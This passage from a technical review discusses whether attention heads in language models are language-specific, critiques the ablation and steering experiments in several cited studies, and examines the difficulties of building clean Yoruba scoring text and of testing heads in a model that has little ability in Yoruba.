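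| XQuAD, Llama | 31.7 | 33.3 | 26.4 | 24.7 |
| XQuAD, Qwen | 10.3 | 10.0 | 7.6 | 6.0 |

Masking the retrieval-transition heads did the most damage on average in every row, but in some rows the effect varied widely between languages. For Llama on XQuAD, it lowered the English score by 15.6 points, compared with 4.9 for retrieval heads, but masking retrieval heads did more damage in Chinese and German. English was also the worst affected language in mathematics, where masking the retrieval-transition heads reduced Llama's accuracy from 73.2% to 3.6%. An English question with an English answer requires no translation, so either the retrieval-transition heads do more than map one language onto another, or the model has to convert its internal representation into words even when it works only in English.

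The errors also suggest that masking retrieval-transition heads damages Qwen's ability to write coherently, with little sign that it changes which language Qwen writes. A language model classified the errors on questions that Qwen answered correctly when intact but wrongly under both kinds of masking. On the German MMLU-ProX questions, incoherent text was the main fault in 13% of cases with retrieval heads masked and 64% with retrieval-transition heads masked. Correct reasoning in the wrong language would count as "other", a category that covered less than 1% of cases in every language when retrieval-transition heads were masked.

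The experiment shows that these heads are important in several languages. It cannot show that the German list matters more for German than for Chinese, because Patel and colleagues tested each list only on its own language. They also don't mention drawing the random heads from the same layers as the listed heads, so part of the difference may come from disrupting the middle of the network.

Taken literally, the masking formula also doesn't have the effect the paper describes. It replaces all of a head's attention scores with the same large negative number, which according to the paper brings the attention weights close to zero. But softmax turns equal scores into equal weights, so the head would average the values at every position rather than output zero. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check what the code does.

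### The same circuit in English and Chinese

Evidence of sharing would be stronger if a whole circuit performed the same steps in two languages. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same but Different*, looked for this in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, using the task in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The circuit has to detect that "John" appears twice, suppress attention to it, and copy the other name. BLOOM ranked the correct name above the repeated one in all of the English sentences and 95% of the Chinese ones, so weak performance in one language could not distort the comparison much.

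The researchers counted how often each head contributed substantially to the residual stream across 50 sentences in each language. The counts for English and Chinese correlated at 0.72, while the counts for this task and a different task in English correlated at only 0.48. Which heads the model used therefore depended more on the task than on the language, although the second correlation suggests that some heads contribute regardless of the task. Using activation patching, the researchers then found that mostly the same heads performed the same steps in both languages.

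The researchers also found similar circuits in GPT-2 small, trained on English, and in a Chinese-only model with the same architecture. Similar algorithms can therefore arise in models that weren't trained on both languages. The BLOOM result matters more for an analysis of heads, because BLOOM uses the same individual heads in both languages.

Zhang and colleagues next tested the past tense, where the two languages differ. English changes the verb, as in "Yesterday I walked", while Chinese uses the same form for the present and the past. In Qwen2-0.5B, some heads in a late layer copied the verb in both languages. Two heads in an earlier layer favoured past-tense forms, and at least one of these heads was often active for English but not for Chinese.

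These two heads come closest to supporting the claim that a head computes something found only in one language. Removing them raised present-tense verbs by 83 places on average but barely changed the ranking of the correct English past-tense verb, so they seem to suppress the present tense. However, they also promote Chinese verbs with the particle 了, which often marks a completed action, and the model might well use them for German or Spanish too. The result therefore better supports the claim that they are active in English and rarely in Chinese than the claim that their function is found only in English.

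Removing the feed-forward networks in the last few layers had a larger effect. The number of English verbs for which the model's top prediction was the correct past-tense form fell from 36 of 62 to 11. In Chinese, the number of correct predictions went from 16 to 15. That score could have fallen much further, so Qwen's weaker Chinese does not explain the contrast. The experiment suggests that much of the processing specific to English grammar happens outside the attention heads, though it would help to know the effect of removing feed-forward networks from other layers.

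### Heads common to many translation directions

Translation is a demanding test of how much a model shares between languages. A model could use separate components for each pair of languages, or it could convert every source sentence into a common representation and write the translation from that. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Interlingua Hypothesis* that much of translation goes through the common representation.

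They studied Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B in all 56 directions between English, Spanish, German, French, Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew. For each direction they took 100 correct translations and measured how much the model's preference for a translation depended on having read the right source sentence:

$$M = \log \pi(r \mid p_{\text{orig}}) - \log \pi(r \mid p_{\text{cf}})$$

Here *r* is the translation, $p_{\text{orig}}$ is a prompt ending with the sentence it translates, and $p_{\text{cf}}$ is the same prompt ending with a different sentence. If the log-probability of *r* is −20 after $p_{\text{orig}}$ and −80 after $p_{\text{cf}}$, *M* is 60. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each head contributes to *M*.

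Some heads ranked in the top 20 for all 56 translation directions, and a head's effect nearly always had the same sign across directions, either favouring the correct translation or opposing it. The translation heads were concentrated in layers 13 and 14 in Llama and in layers 15 to 20 in Aya. The effects of the top heads were several times smaller when the model only had to copy the source sentence, so these heads do more than copy text.

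Brinton and colleagues also replaced the outputs of the top ten heads for each target language with their averages. Translation quality fell in all eight languages in both models, by roughly twice as much as when they did the same to random heads from the same layers. About half of the drop could therefore come from disturbing any ten heads in those layers. Ablating the top heads also made the models worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers on GlobalMMLU, a multiple-choice test in many languages that involves no translation. The effect on judgements of grammar was smaller. As with the retrieval-transition heads, nobody tested the heads chosen for Hindi on translation into German.

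The quality of the translations provides separate evidence. Brinton and colleagues fitted a model with one number for each source language and one for each target:

$$\text{BLEU}_{ST} \approx \mu + \alpha_S + \beta_T$$

This explained 93% of the variance in BLEU scores for Llama and 88% for Aya, which leaves little variance to be explained by strengths specific to one language pair. The target language mattered much more than the source, although the researchers note that BLEU may cause some of this asymmetry. Head rankings in Chiang and colleagues' older translation models also depended more on the target language than on the source.

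A good fit does not prove that the machinery is shared, because a separate circuit for every direction would produce the same scores if the quality of each depended on how much the model had learned of its two languages. But a result from Brinton and colleagues is hard to explain with separate circuits. They trained Llama further on untranslated text, mostly in Xhosa, a South African language, and its BLEU score for translating Xhosa into English rose from 16.8 to 24.8. Training on paired Xhosa and English sentences raised it to 24.9. In the smaller TinyAya-3B, untranslated text gave 73% of the gain from paired sentences.

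These findings support the view that important heads usually serve many languages. The LAHIS perplexity results are compatible with this view, because a head can take part in every translation direction and still matter somewhat more for Hindi than for French.

### Steering with the LAHIS heads

Liu and colleagues tested whether their language-specific heads could control a model's output. Mistral-7B often wrote English summaries of articles in other languages, even when the prompt was in the article's language. This is called off-target generation. They removed some of the heads that scored highest for English, then used an automatic classifier to identify the language of 100 summaries for each of five languages.

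| Article language | English heads removed | Summaries in the right language, before | After | Quality (BERTScore), before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5% | 67% | 100% | 57.4 | 71.7 |
| Vietnamese | 5% | 35% | 100% | 50.2 | 80.3 |
| Hindi | 1% | 74% | 100% | 70.2 | 85.6 |
| Japanese | 1% | 99% | 100% | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Thai | 1% | 78% | 100% | 59.0 | 69.1 |

The percentages are of all heads in the model, so 5% is about 51 heads and 1% is about ten. The large change in Vietnamese is direct evidence that removing certain heads changes which language the model writes. With 100 summaries per language, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3% even if none of the summaries failed.

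The results include no control in which random heads were removed, so they cannot show that removing English heads in particular was necessary. The choice between English and Thai happens largely at the start of the summary, because a model that has begun in Thai tends to continue in Thai. If the first English word has a probability of 0.52 and the first Thai word 0.48, a small disturbance anywhere in the network could change the language of the whole summary. Removing random heads from the same layers, or removing the Hindi heads, before summarising Thai articles would show how often this happens. If removing the Hindi heads also restored the Thai summaries, the effect would have little to do with English.

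Liu and colleagues don't explain why they removed 5% for two languages and 1% for the others. If they tried several values and kept the best for each language, they should have tested those values on new articles.

The rise in BERTScore is also weak evidence that the summaries improved. An accurate English summary scores badly against a Thai reference, so changing the language raises the score by itself. Japanese is the most informative case because nearly all the summaries were already in Japanese. Their quality hardly changed, so removing ten English heads did little harm to the model's Japanese. There is no such check on the 51 heads removed for Spanish and Vietnamese.

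A second experiment tested which language a model takes information from. The prompt contained conflicting descriptions of Alice's profession in two languages. For example, she was a scientist in the Chinese text and a teacher in the Hindi text. Liu and colleagues then asked in English what she did. All three models tended to choose the second description, probably because it was closer to the question. Strengthening the heads for the first language, or switching off those for the second, raised the preference for the first description by about 10 percentage points and lowered the preference for the second by about 12.

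The answers were in English throughout, so this result is not evidence about what sets the output language. It may only reflect harm to one language, since a model without its Hindi heads would read the Hindi sentence less well and rely more on the Chinese one. If so, the experiment supports the claim that the heads matter more for Hindi than for Chinese, with a measure other than perplexity. A random control would be useful here too, because weakening the model in any way might reduce its preference for the nearer description.

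### Heads that carry the language of the answer

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence about output language. The researchers showed Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, pictures of coloured shapes and asked about them in English, German, French or Chinese. They looked for the heads that set the output language by using activation patching between two runs that differed in both the picture and the language.

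Suppose the researchers ask a model about a circle in French and, in a separate run, about a star in German. They then copy a head's output from the French run into the German one. The head carries the shape if the answer becomes "Kreis" (German for "circle"), and the language if it becomes "étoile" (French for "star"). Neither run would produce "étoile" without the patch, so the head cannot have simply copied the French run's answer.

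Gandikota and colleagues selected 16 of the 1,152 heads in this way, all in the second half of the model, and tested them on new pictures. Patching all 16 changed the language in 95.3% of cases and never changed the shape. Patching 16 random heads changed neither the language nor the shape. Patching a different set of 32 heads, which read the image, changed the shape in 82.0% of cases and never changed the language. These results clearly separated meaning from language, on a task with one-word answers. The paper also cites studies of text models, including *Translation Heads* by Lasnier and others (2026), in which researchers used a small set of heads to separate a concept from its output language.

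The same 16 heads serve all four languages. When the researchers set the heads to their average output for English, every answer came out in English. Using the averages for the other three languages also produced answers in the intended language in most cases. The heads therefore carry a different signal for each language, rather than each head being dedicated to one language.

Removing the heads gave a less clear result. The next table shows the percentage of non-English questions that the model answered in English.

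| Intervention | German | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the 16 language heads | 99.6% | 88.4% | 0% |
| Zero the 16 and 64 further selected heads | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Zero the 16 and 64 random heads | 92% | 85% | 0% |
| Zero only the 64 further heads | 0% | 12% | 0% |

Zeroing the 16 heads made the model default to English instead of German or French, but it still answered in Chinese. Setting the heads to their English average also turned every Chinese answer into English, so the heads do affect Chinese, which zeroing alone would not have shown. Chinese seems to have a second copy of the language signal, and either copy is enough to keep the answer in Chinese. The second copy appears in the residual stream within the first few layers and reaches the output through a wider set of heads and the late feed-forward networks.

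Ablation and patching gave different results for the same heads, and ablation alone would have made them look specific to German and French. The same could happen with LAHIS, because a language whose signal travels by two routes will appear to depend less on any one set of heads than a language with a single route. The study did not include a low-resource language, so it isn't known which pattern Yoruba would follow.

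LAHIS mostly selects heads in the lower layers, while these 16 are all in layer 19 or above of a 36-layer model. LAHIS could easily miss such heads, because a head that sets the output language may barely affect the loss on running text. This comparison is between different models, though, and Liu and colleagues did change Mistral's output language with their English heads. Still, researchers looking for heads that set the output language should test for that directly.

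The 16 heads may not be the whole mechanism, even for German and French. On a harder task with drawings of objects, zeroing the heads produced English in only 23.7% of runs across the three languages, although setting them to their English average still produced English every time. On photographs, setting them to that average changed 96.5% of non-English answers into English.

### Neurons and features as alternative units

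Attention heads may be the wrong unit to study for some of these questions. In the image experiment, patching the 16 language heads changed the language in only 0.9% of cases when the researchers held the last three feed-forward networks at their original values. The heads supply the language, and the feed-forward networks use it to produce the word. Similarly, in the English past-tense experiment, the late feed-forward networks did much of the language-specific processing.

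A feed-forward network consists of thousands of neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tang and others suggesting that a small subset of neurons governs a model's ability in a language. According to Zhang and colleagues, the same study changed the output language by switching such neurons on and off. This supports the same claim about output language as the image experiment, but using smaller components. Neurons allow a finer search than heads, but a model has far more of them, so a study needs stricter controls to rule out high scores that arise by chance. Unlike retrieval heads, neurons also cannot fetch information from earlier words.

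Features are directions in a model's internal state, and one feature can draw on many heads and neurons. Researchers often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent each internal state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Brinton and colleagues build on a 2025 study by Brinkmann and others, which found that models represent grammatical concepts in a form shared by very different languages. Changing those representations had predictable effects within a language and in translation. This is evidence that the computations behind such concepts are not specific to one language.

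Gandikota and colleagues showed, without using an autoencoder, that a direction can sometimes replace a set of heads. They took the average difference between the 16 heads' combined output in French and in English, and added it to the residual stream at layer 24. On new pictures, this switched every English answer to French. On text-only prompts, it worked in 65% of cases for French, 60% for German and 100% for Chinese. But when they calculated the direction from the drawings of objects instead of the coloured shapes, it never produced French on text-only prompts and produced German in only 7% of cases, so a direction that works on one task may fail on another.

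Both methods are harder to use for a language with little text. Computing an average direction requires enough examples in which the model answers correctly in that language, and a sparse autoencoder trained mostly on English may have few useful features for Yoruba.

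## Finding Yoruba text fit for scoring heads

Scoring attention heads takes far less text than training a sparse autoencoder. Liu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia tokens per language, and there is much more Yoruba than that online. Suitable text is harder to find, because pages labelled as Yoruba may be in another language, much of the genuine text is scripture, and spelling varies from page to page. Spelling also affects how many tokens a Yoruba word is split into, and this can change which heads score highly.

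### The amount of text available

Sketch Engine's *yoWaC*, a crawl of the Yoruba web from 2012, held 2.8 million words. The web corpora used to train current language models hold far more. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took Yoruba text from three of them to train models on African languages: 90.1 million tokens from FineWeb2, 99.3 million from MADLAD-400 and 68.3 million from WURA, as counted by the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3. A sample of 500,000 tokens, roughly what LAHIS needs, is 0.2% of their combined 258 million.

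All three corpora draw on web crawls, so they probably share pages and contain less distinct text than their combined size suggests. Researchers who score heads on one corpus and test them on another should first remove the pages that appear in both.

Much larger counts of Yoruba text need checking. *The African Languages Lab* (Wang, Ajibola and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.36 billion tokens of Yoruba, nine times as many as Yu and colleagues found. It also reports over three times as much Yoruba as Swahili, whereas Yu and colleagues found eleven times as much Swahili as Yoruba. Wang and colleagues combined several large collections of translated sentences, and repeated sentences may explain part of the difference.

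Liu and colleagues used text from Wikipedia, which is much smaller in Yoruba. The training text for Oyo-BERT, a Yoruba model in *YoNER* (2026), included 11 MB of Yoruba Wikipedia. At seven or eight bytes per word, allowing for accented letters, that is around 1.5 million words, which is still enough for scoring heads.

Many Yoruba Wikipedia articles could be stubs written from a template. mxronga's *wiki-yo*, a 2024 copy on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, is 21.4 MB and has at least 10,000 entries. If each entry is an article, the average is at most about 2 KB, or around 300 words. Repetitive articles would favour heads that copy from earlier text, as may have happened with Indonesian in Llama-3.2-3B. A researcher could group the articles that open with nearly the same sentence and keep only a few from each group.

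### The text a model trained on

Even when there is enough text to score heads, the model may have learned little Yoruba, because Yoruba training text is very scarce. *FineWeb2* (2025) lists 50.9 billion words of Vietnamese, one of the languages in which Liu and colleagues found specialised heads. Since every word is at least one token, FineWeb2 has at least 560 times as much Vietnamese as Yoruba. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* that all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2's documents.

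Developers of open models often publish only a rough breakdown of their training text. *Lugha-Llama* (Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 trained on 15 trillion tokens, of which 8% were not English. Patel and colleagues estimated closer to 5%. Neither figure gives the share of Yoruba. If Meta had used all 258 million Yoruba tokens in the web corpora once, they would have made up about 0.0017% of the training text. The real share could be higher if Meta had other sources or repeated the text, and lower if its filters removed some of it.

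The amount of training text seems to matter. Azime and colleagues compared 14 African languages by their share of FineWeb2 and by GPT-4o's performance relative to English. The rank correlation between the two was 0.85 for classifying topics and 0.64 for translation. With so few languages, the exact values are uncertain.

Some researchers who train existing models further on African languages publish how much of the added text is Yoruba. Yu and colleagues repeated their Yoruba text four times to get 1.03 billion tokens, about 4% of a 25-billion-token mixture. They also added 17 million tokens of Yoruba that GPT-4.1 had translated from English. One of the models they trained this way was Llama 3.1 8B, so a researcher could score its heads before and after the extra training. If some heads became important for Yoruba but not for Vietnamese, which was not in the mixture, the added text would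 be the likely cause. Those heads might still be important for several African languages, because the training covered 20 of them.

The scoring text for such a comparison has to come from outside the three web corpora. Otherwise the adapted model would be predicting pages it had trained on four times, while the original model might never have trained on them.

### Pages in the wrong language

Web corpora rely on automatic classifiers to identify Yoruba pages. Alabi and colleagues name AfroLID, GlotLID and OpenLID as three that cover African languages. Azime and colleagues warn that their findings depend heavily on the classifier used to build a corpus.

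A language classifier that is almost always right can still produce a poor corpus for a rare language. FineWeb2 has over 4 billion documents in languages other than English. If a classifier mistakes one in every 100,000 of them for Yoruba, it adds about 40,000 wrong pages to the Yoruba corpus. If it also finds 100,000 real Yoruba pages, 29% of the corpus is in another language. Testing the classifier on equal numbers of sentences in each language would not reveal this problem.

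Closely related languages are probably the hardest to exclude. Jimoh and colleagues list Itsekiri, Ifè and several varieties of Ede in the same small branch as Yoruba. English poses a different problem because it often appears within Yoruba text. Adebara, Toyin and colleagues (2025) note in *Where Are We?* that many African languages lack text input options and spell checkers on social media, so users often switch between their language and a dominant foreign one. On mixed text, a head that matters for English would also get a higher importance score for Yoruba.

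To try to remove bad pages, Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023), in *MADLAD-400*, identified the language of every sentence and labelled each document with the language of most of its sentences. They then counted a sentence as questionable if, for example, its language differed from the document's, it was very short or long, or more than a fifth of its characters were digits and symbols. They removed any document with over 20% questionable sentences or fewer than five sentences. In the half of their languages with the least text, the uncleaned version was typically about four times the size of the cleaned one.

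Kudugunta and colleagues also looked at 20 documents in each of 498 languages, and dropped 79 languages as a result. But two people did most of this work, and they did not speak most of the languages. A sample of 20 is also too small to show that a corpus is clean. If 5% of the documents were in the wrong language, there would be a 36% chance that the sample contained none of them.

Scoring heads requires little text, so researchers can have its language checked by hand. A Yoruba reader could check 200 random passages from the scoring sample in a day or two. If all 200 were in Yoruba, probably less than 1.5% of the passages in the whole sample would be in another language.

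### Scripture, news and machine translation

Correctly labelled text can still be a poor sample of Yoruba. Túbòsún, Aremu and colleagues (2026) report in *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* that Bible translations and Jehovah's Witness publications make up most of the Yoruba in the standard multilingual corpora. This is common among smaller languages. Kudugunta and colleagues found a significant amount of Bible text in 141 of the 498 languages they examined, and Jehovah's Witness text in 37.

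Secular Yoruba writing is scarce partly because of language policy. English is Nigeria's official language, and Adebara and colleagues say that major newspapers and government publications in Africa are mostly in English, French or Portuguese. BBC Yoruba and three other news sources supplied only 34 MB of text for Oyo-BERT.

Scripture would distort a comparison between languages. If the Yoruba sample is mostly scripture and the Korean sample is mostly encyclopedia articles, a head that helps with biblical names or repeated phrases could appear on the Yoruba list and not on the Korean one. Removing it would hurt performance on the Yoruba sample more than on the Korean one, so the specificity matrix would make a difference in genre look like a difference in language.

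A growing share of the available Yoruba text is machine-translated. To enlarge the training set for Oyo-BERT, its developers translated over 1 GB of English into Yoruba with NLLB, an open translation model. The resulting corpus was 1.93 GB, more than 80% of it machine-translated. Such text may follow English phrasing closely and repeat the translation model's mistakes, so it is a poor basis for claims about how a model handles Yoruba. Once it reaches the web, crawlers will collect it along with other text.

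The ÌròyìnSpeech corpus avoids several of these problems. It contains 24,905 sentences with 275,897 words, enough to match the amount of text in the LAHIS study. About 11,000 sentences come from news collections, and the project's editors wrote or adapted the rest. They checked the tone marks and underdots by hand.

However, the editors prepared the sentences for volunteers to read aloud, which limits their use for scoring heads:

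- The sentences average 11 words and stand alone, so there is little earlier text for a head to copy from. The comparison languages should also use single sentences.
- The editors replaced many foreign and non-Yoruba names with Yoruba ones, turning the Nigerian city of Kaduna into Ọ̀yọ́, for example. Many statements are therefore false, and heads that help recall facts may seem less useful than they are.
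- They split long sentences and kept no complete record of the sources, so parts of one article could end up in both the scoring and test sets. It would be safer to test on a different corpus.

### Four words with the same letters

In Yoruba, *ọkọ* means "husband", *ọkọ́* "hoe", *ọkọ̀* "vehicle" and *ọ̀kọ̀* "spear". Without tone marks and underdots, all four become *oko*, which means "farm". Most Yoruba text online lacks these marks, according to Túbòsún and colleagues, because writers don't have suitable tools for typing them.

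Leaving out marks changes both what a sentence means and what the tokenizer receives. Computers store text as numbered characters called code points. UTF-8, the usual encoding, stores each code point as one to four bytes, with one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and two or three for most accented ones. Here is one sentence in three spellings:

| Spelling | Sentence | Literal reading | Bytes |
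|---|---|---|---|
| All marks | Mo ra ọkọ̀ | I bought a vehicle | 15 |
| Underdots only | Mo ra ọkọ | I bought a husband | 13 |
| No marks | Mo ra oko | I bought a farm | 9 |

Many tokenizers, including Llama 3's, start from bytes and merge sequences that were frequent in the text used to build them. A sentence therefore produces at most as many tokens as it has bytes, and fewer if the tokenizer can merge some of its sequences. A tokenizer built mostly from English text can merge many English words into single tokens, but few Yoruba words written with all their marks.

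The usual measure is token fertility, the average number of tokens a tokenizer splits a word into. If 1,000 words become 2,500 tokens, the fertility is 2.5. Fertility depends on the spelling as well as the language, so researchers should measure it on the exact text they use for scoring. A figure from web pages that omit diacritics could be far too low for a corpus that marks them carefully.

### One letter, several encodings

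Even text with every mark in place can reach the tokenizer in different forms. Unicode, the standard that assigns code points, allows two versions of *à* that look identical on screen. One is a single code point, and the other is a plain *a* followed by a code point for the grave accent.

The letter *ọ̀* has no single code point, and Unicode's rules no longer allow anyone to add one. Software can build it in four ways:

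- *o*, then a dot below, then a grave accent
- *o*, then a grave accent, then a dot below
- *ọ*, then a grave accent
- *ò*, then a dot below

Normalisation converts these to a single form. Normalisation Form C (NFC) combines marks with letters where it can, and gives the third version. Form D (NFD) separates every mark and gives the first. Neither replaces lookalikes, such as a short vertical line below the letter instead of a dot, so researchers have to do that separately.

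Careful editing does not prevent these inconsistencies. When Túbòsún and colleagues prepared their hand-checked corpus for release, they found that 15,451 of its 25,001 lines (62%) were not in NFC. Both versions of a letter often appeared in the same sentence, and 35 sentences used the vertical line. They corrected the encoding throughout, but 91% of the sentences still contain at least one letter that takes two code points. A program that treats each code point as a letter may therefore separate a vowel from its tone mark.

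The marks may also be wrong. Túbòsún and colleagues matched 1,112 of their sentences to earlier versions in the news collections, which native speakers had already checked. A third of the sentences differed in at least one tone mark or underdot, though 95.5% of the words were identical. Some changes corrected errors, while others probably introduced new ones.

Software can add missing marks, but simple methods make many errors. Túbòsún and colleagues built a demonstration program that replaces each unmarked word with a marked form from its training text, using pairs of neighbouring words to choose between alternatives. They trained one version on MENYO-20k, a collection of translated news and other text. It got 84.7% of words right on other sentences from that collection, but only 78.1% on sentences from ÌròyìnSpeech. A better program would make fewer errors, but any program that favours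 common forms will tend to replace rare words with common ones, making the text easier to predict than real Yoruba.

### How word fragments can look like language

Liu and colleagues suggest that high-scoring heads capture patterns specific to a language. They connect the concentration of these heads in the lower layers with earlier evidence that heads there differ more from one another. For Yoruba, another plausible explanation is that some of these heads join word fragments. Such heads would matter more where the tokenizer splits words into more pieces.

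An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose removing a head raises the loss by 0.02 on tokens that begin a word and by 0.30 on tokens that continue one, in every language. In a language with a fertility of 1.2, one token in six continues a word, so the average rise is

$$\tfrac{5}{6}(0.02) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.30) \approx 0.07$$

In a language with a fertility of 3, two tokens in three continue a word, and the average is

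$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.02) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.30) \approx 0.21$$

The head seems three times as important in the second language, although it does the same job equally well in both. Per word, the gap is wider, at 0.62 compared with 0.08. A specificity matrix would mark the head as specific to the second language, and the result would hold up on new text and against random heads from the same layers.

In this example, averaging the loss separately over tokens that begin words and tokens that continue them would reveal the problem, because the two languages would have the same average for each type. This separation is useful for any language and requires no extra runs of the model.

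It does not fully solve the problem for Yoruba, because a tone mark can be all that distinguishes one word from another. After *ọkọ*, the next token might be a grave accent (making the word "vehicle"), an acute accent ("hoe") or a space ("husband"). A head that improves this prediction may be using the meaning of the sentence, even when the predicted token is only an accent. Researchers should therefore report tone marks as a third group.

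Inconsistent encoding is another possible source of error. If some pages use combined letters and others use separate marks, a head could lower the loss by tracking which form the page has used so far. Mixed encoding would probably also add to the noise that inflates LAHIS scores.

### Separating spelling from Yoruba

The cleanest control is to score the same text in both NFC and NFD. The two versions look the same and differ only in their code points. If a head ranks 10th for one version and 200th for the other, its score depends heavily on the encoding. Researchers need to compare the token sequences first, because some tokenizers normalise text automatically, which would give both versions the same tokens.

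Scoring heads on the text with its marks removed tests for larger effects of spelling. A head that remains important in unmarked text is not responding only to rare accented characters. If its importance falls, the reason is unclear, because removing marks also merges different words. Measuring the loss only on words spelled the same in both versions, such as *mo* and *ra*, removes some of this ambiguity.

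The opposite change, replacing every *o* with *ọ* and every *e* with *ẹ* in English text, may be more informative. If the heads on the Yoruba list become much more important for this altered English, they are probably responding to the unusual characters. If they remain unimportant, unusual characters alone do not explain their Yoruba scores.

Comparisons with real languages are also necessary, because altered English is unlike anything in the training text. Vietnamese is a good choice because it shares *ọ*, *ẹ* and vowels with acute and grave accents with Yoruba, but the two languages are unrelated. Heads that matter for both are more likely to handle shared spelling than anything particular to Yoruba. Igbo, another Nigerian language with dotted vowels, has slightly more text than Yoruba in the corpora that Yu and colleagues used. It belongs to the same wider language family as Yoruba, so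 a head that matters for these two languages but not Vietnamese might reflect related grammar or vocabulary, or the Nigerian subject matter of both samples. At least one comparison language should have nearly the same fertility as the Yoruba text.

Parallel text, which has the same content in several languages, removes differences in subject matter, but it is scarce for Yoruba. Among the languages for which Kudugunta and colleagues had translated training sentences, Yoruba had the fewest. FLORES-200, the most widely used multilingual set, has known problems that Azime and colleagues blame for low translation scores in Yoruba. Datasets built from it have the same problems. MENYO-20k is not built from FLORES, but it pairs Yoruba only with English. A researcher who uses FLORES should first have a Yoruba reader correct a sample and check whether the corrections change the head rankings.

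Parallel text also tends to come from one domain, so the heads need testing on others. *LORELEI Yoruba Representative Language Pack* (Tracey, Ryant and colleagues, 2024) provides text from discussion forums, news agencies, blogs and other websites, under licence from the Linguistic Data Consortium. A study could select heads using news text, then remove them and measure the effect on forum posts and scripture. If removing the heads harms performance only on news, they are specific to Yoruba news rather than to Yoruba in general.

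Even a list of heads that passes all these tests may apply only to Standard Yoruba. ÌròyìnSpeech follows the usage of Nigerian broadcasters and leaves out regional dialects and the varieties of Benin and Togo. Researchers could use YORULECT, a collection of parallel text and speech in regional dialects, to test whether removing the same heads does similar damage in those dialects. They would need to check spelling again, because a tokenizer may split a dialect's less familiar written forms into more tokens than it does Standard Yoruba.

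## Measuring the effect of a head when the model is weak in Yoruba

Clean text is enough to score heads, but testing them by ablation also requires a model with some ability in Yoruba, because ablation measures how much performance drops when a head is removed. Suppose a model guesses on every question in a four-option test and gets about 25% right. Its score will stay at about 25% whether we remove its most important head for Yoruba or a useless one. Because of this floor effect, the experiment can't distinguish the two heads.

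Activation patching fails for the same reason, since a model that never gives correct answers has nothing to restore.

A null result from such a test is therefore not evidence that a head is unimportant. The head may matter for something the model can do, such as predicting the end of a common word. Researchers need to find an ability the intact model has before they remove a head.

### Scores of open models in Yoruba

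Researchers can only remove heads from models whose weights are public. The most useful Yoruba scores for small open-weight models come from *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024), which covers 16 African languages with three human-translated tests. AfriMMLU consists of four-option knowledge questions, AfriXNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and AfriMGSM consists of school mathematics problems.

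Buzaaba and colleagues tested several open models on all three, with five to eight solved examples in each prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Lugha-Llama-math is Llama 3.1 8B trained further on African-language text and English web pages about mathematics.

| Model | AfriMMLU | AfriXNLI | AfriMGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 33.3 | about 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Yoruba | 30.8 | 35.3 | 5.2 |
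| Aya-101 13B, Yoruba | 33.6 | 37.2 | 3.6 |
| Lugha-Llama-math 8B, Yoruba | 36.2 | 40.3 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 61.4 | 50.8 | 16.0 |

AfriXNLI has 600 questions per language, so a model that guessed at random would score between about 29.6% and 37.1% in 95% of attempts. Llama scored 35.3%, which is within that range. On AfriMGSM, Llama solved 13 of 250 problems.

On AfriMMLU, Llama got 154 of the 500 questions right, significantly more than the 125 expected from guessing. But if it knew *k* answers and guessed the others,

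$$k + \frac{500 - k}{4} = 154$$

and *k* is about 39. An ablation experiment would be looking for damage to 39 answers among 500. Even these may not all depend on reading Yoruba. Buzaaba and colleagues note that many questions look similar across languages because they share mathematical symbols and names, and the instructions in the prompt are in English. Scrambling the Yoruba words in each question and testing the intact model again would show how much of the score depends on them.

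Larger models do better. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a harder test with ten options per question, so guessing gives about 10%.

| Open model | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 40.8 | 0.6 |
| Aya-32B | 40.8 | 3.9 |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 62.0 | 13.5 |
| Phi4-14B | 71.5 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.8 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.5 | 32.4 |
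| Qwen3-235B | 73.5 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 57.0 |

A score of 0.6% or 3.9% is too low to come from guessing. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering, and the most likely explanation is that these two often failed to reach an answer in the required form. Such a score shows that a model can't complete the test, but it gives little idea of how much Yoruba the model understands.

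Gemma 3 27B is a more promising model to study. By the same calculation as before, it could answer about 2,900 of the 11,759 test questions without guessing, so its score has plenty of room to fall. The questions may contain translation errors, however, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated them. Professional translators checked samples in 15 languages, and law in Yoruba was the only subject in any of those languages that needed a complete retranslation.

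The *AfroBench* results from Azime and colleagues are averages over 14 African languages, including Yoruba, so they can suggest a suitable test but can't establish that a model does well enough in Yoruba. Gemma 3 27B averaged 55.2% on classifying requests such as "play music" by intent, 62.4% on reading comprehension, and 44.4% on AfriMMLU. According to *AfroBench*, there are 40 possible intents, so guessing would score about 2.5%. The intent test has the largest gap between the model's score and guessing, and it has 640 questions per language.

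Aya-23, the model with the most evidence for language-specific heads, may be a poor choice for studying them in Yoruba. Liu and colleagues found their specialised heads in this model, but its 8-billion-parameter version had the lowest overall average of the 13 models that Adebara and colleagues evaluated on Sahara, a collection of tests in African languages. It scored 11.2, compared with 29.2 for Llama 3.1 8B.

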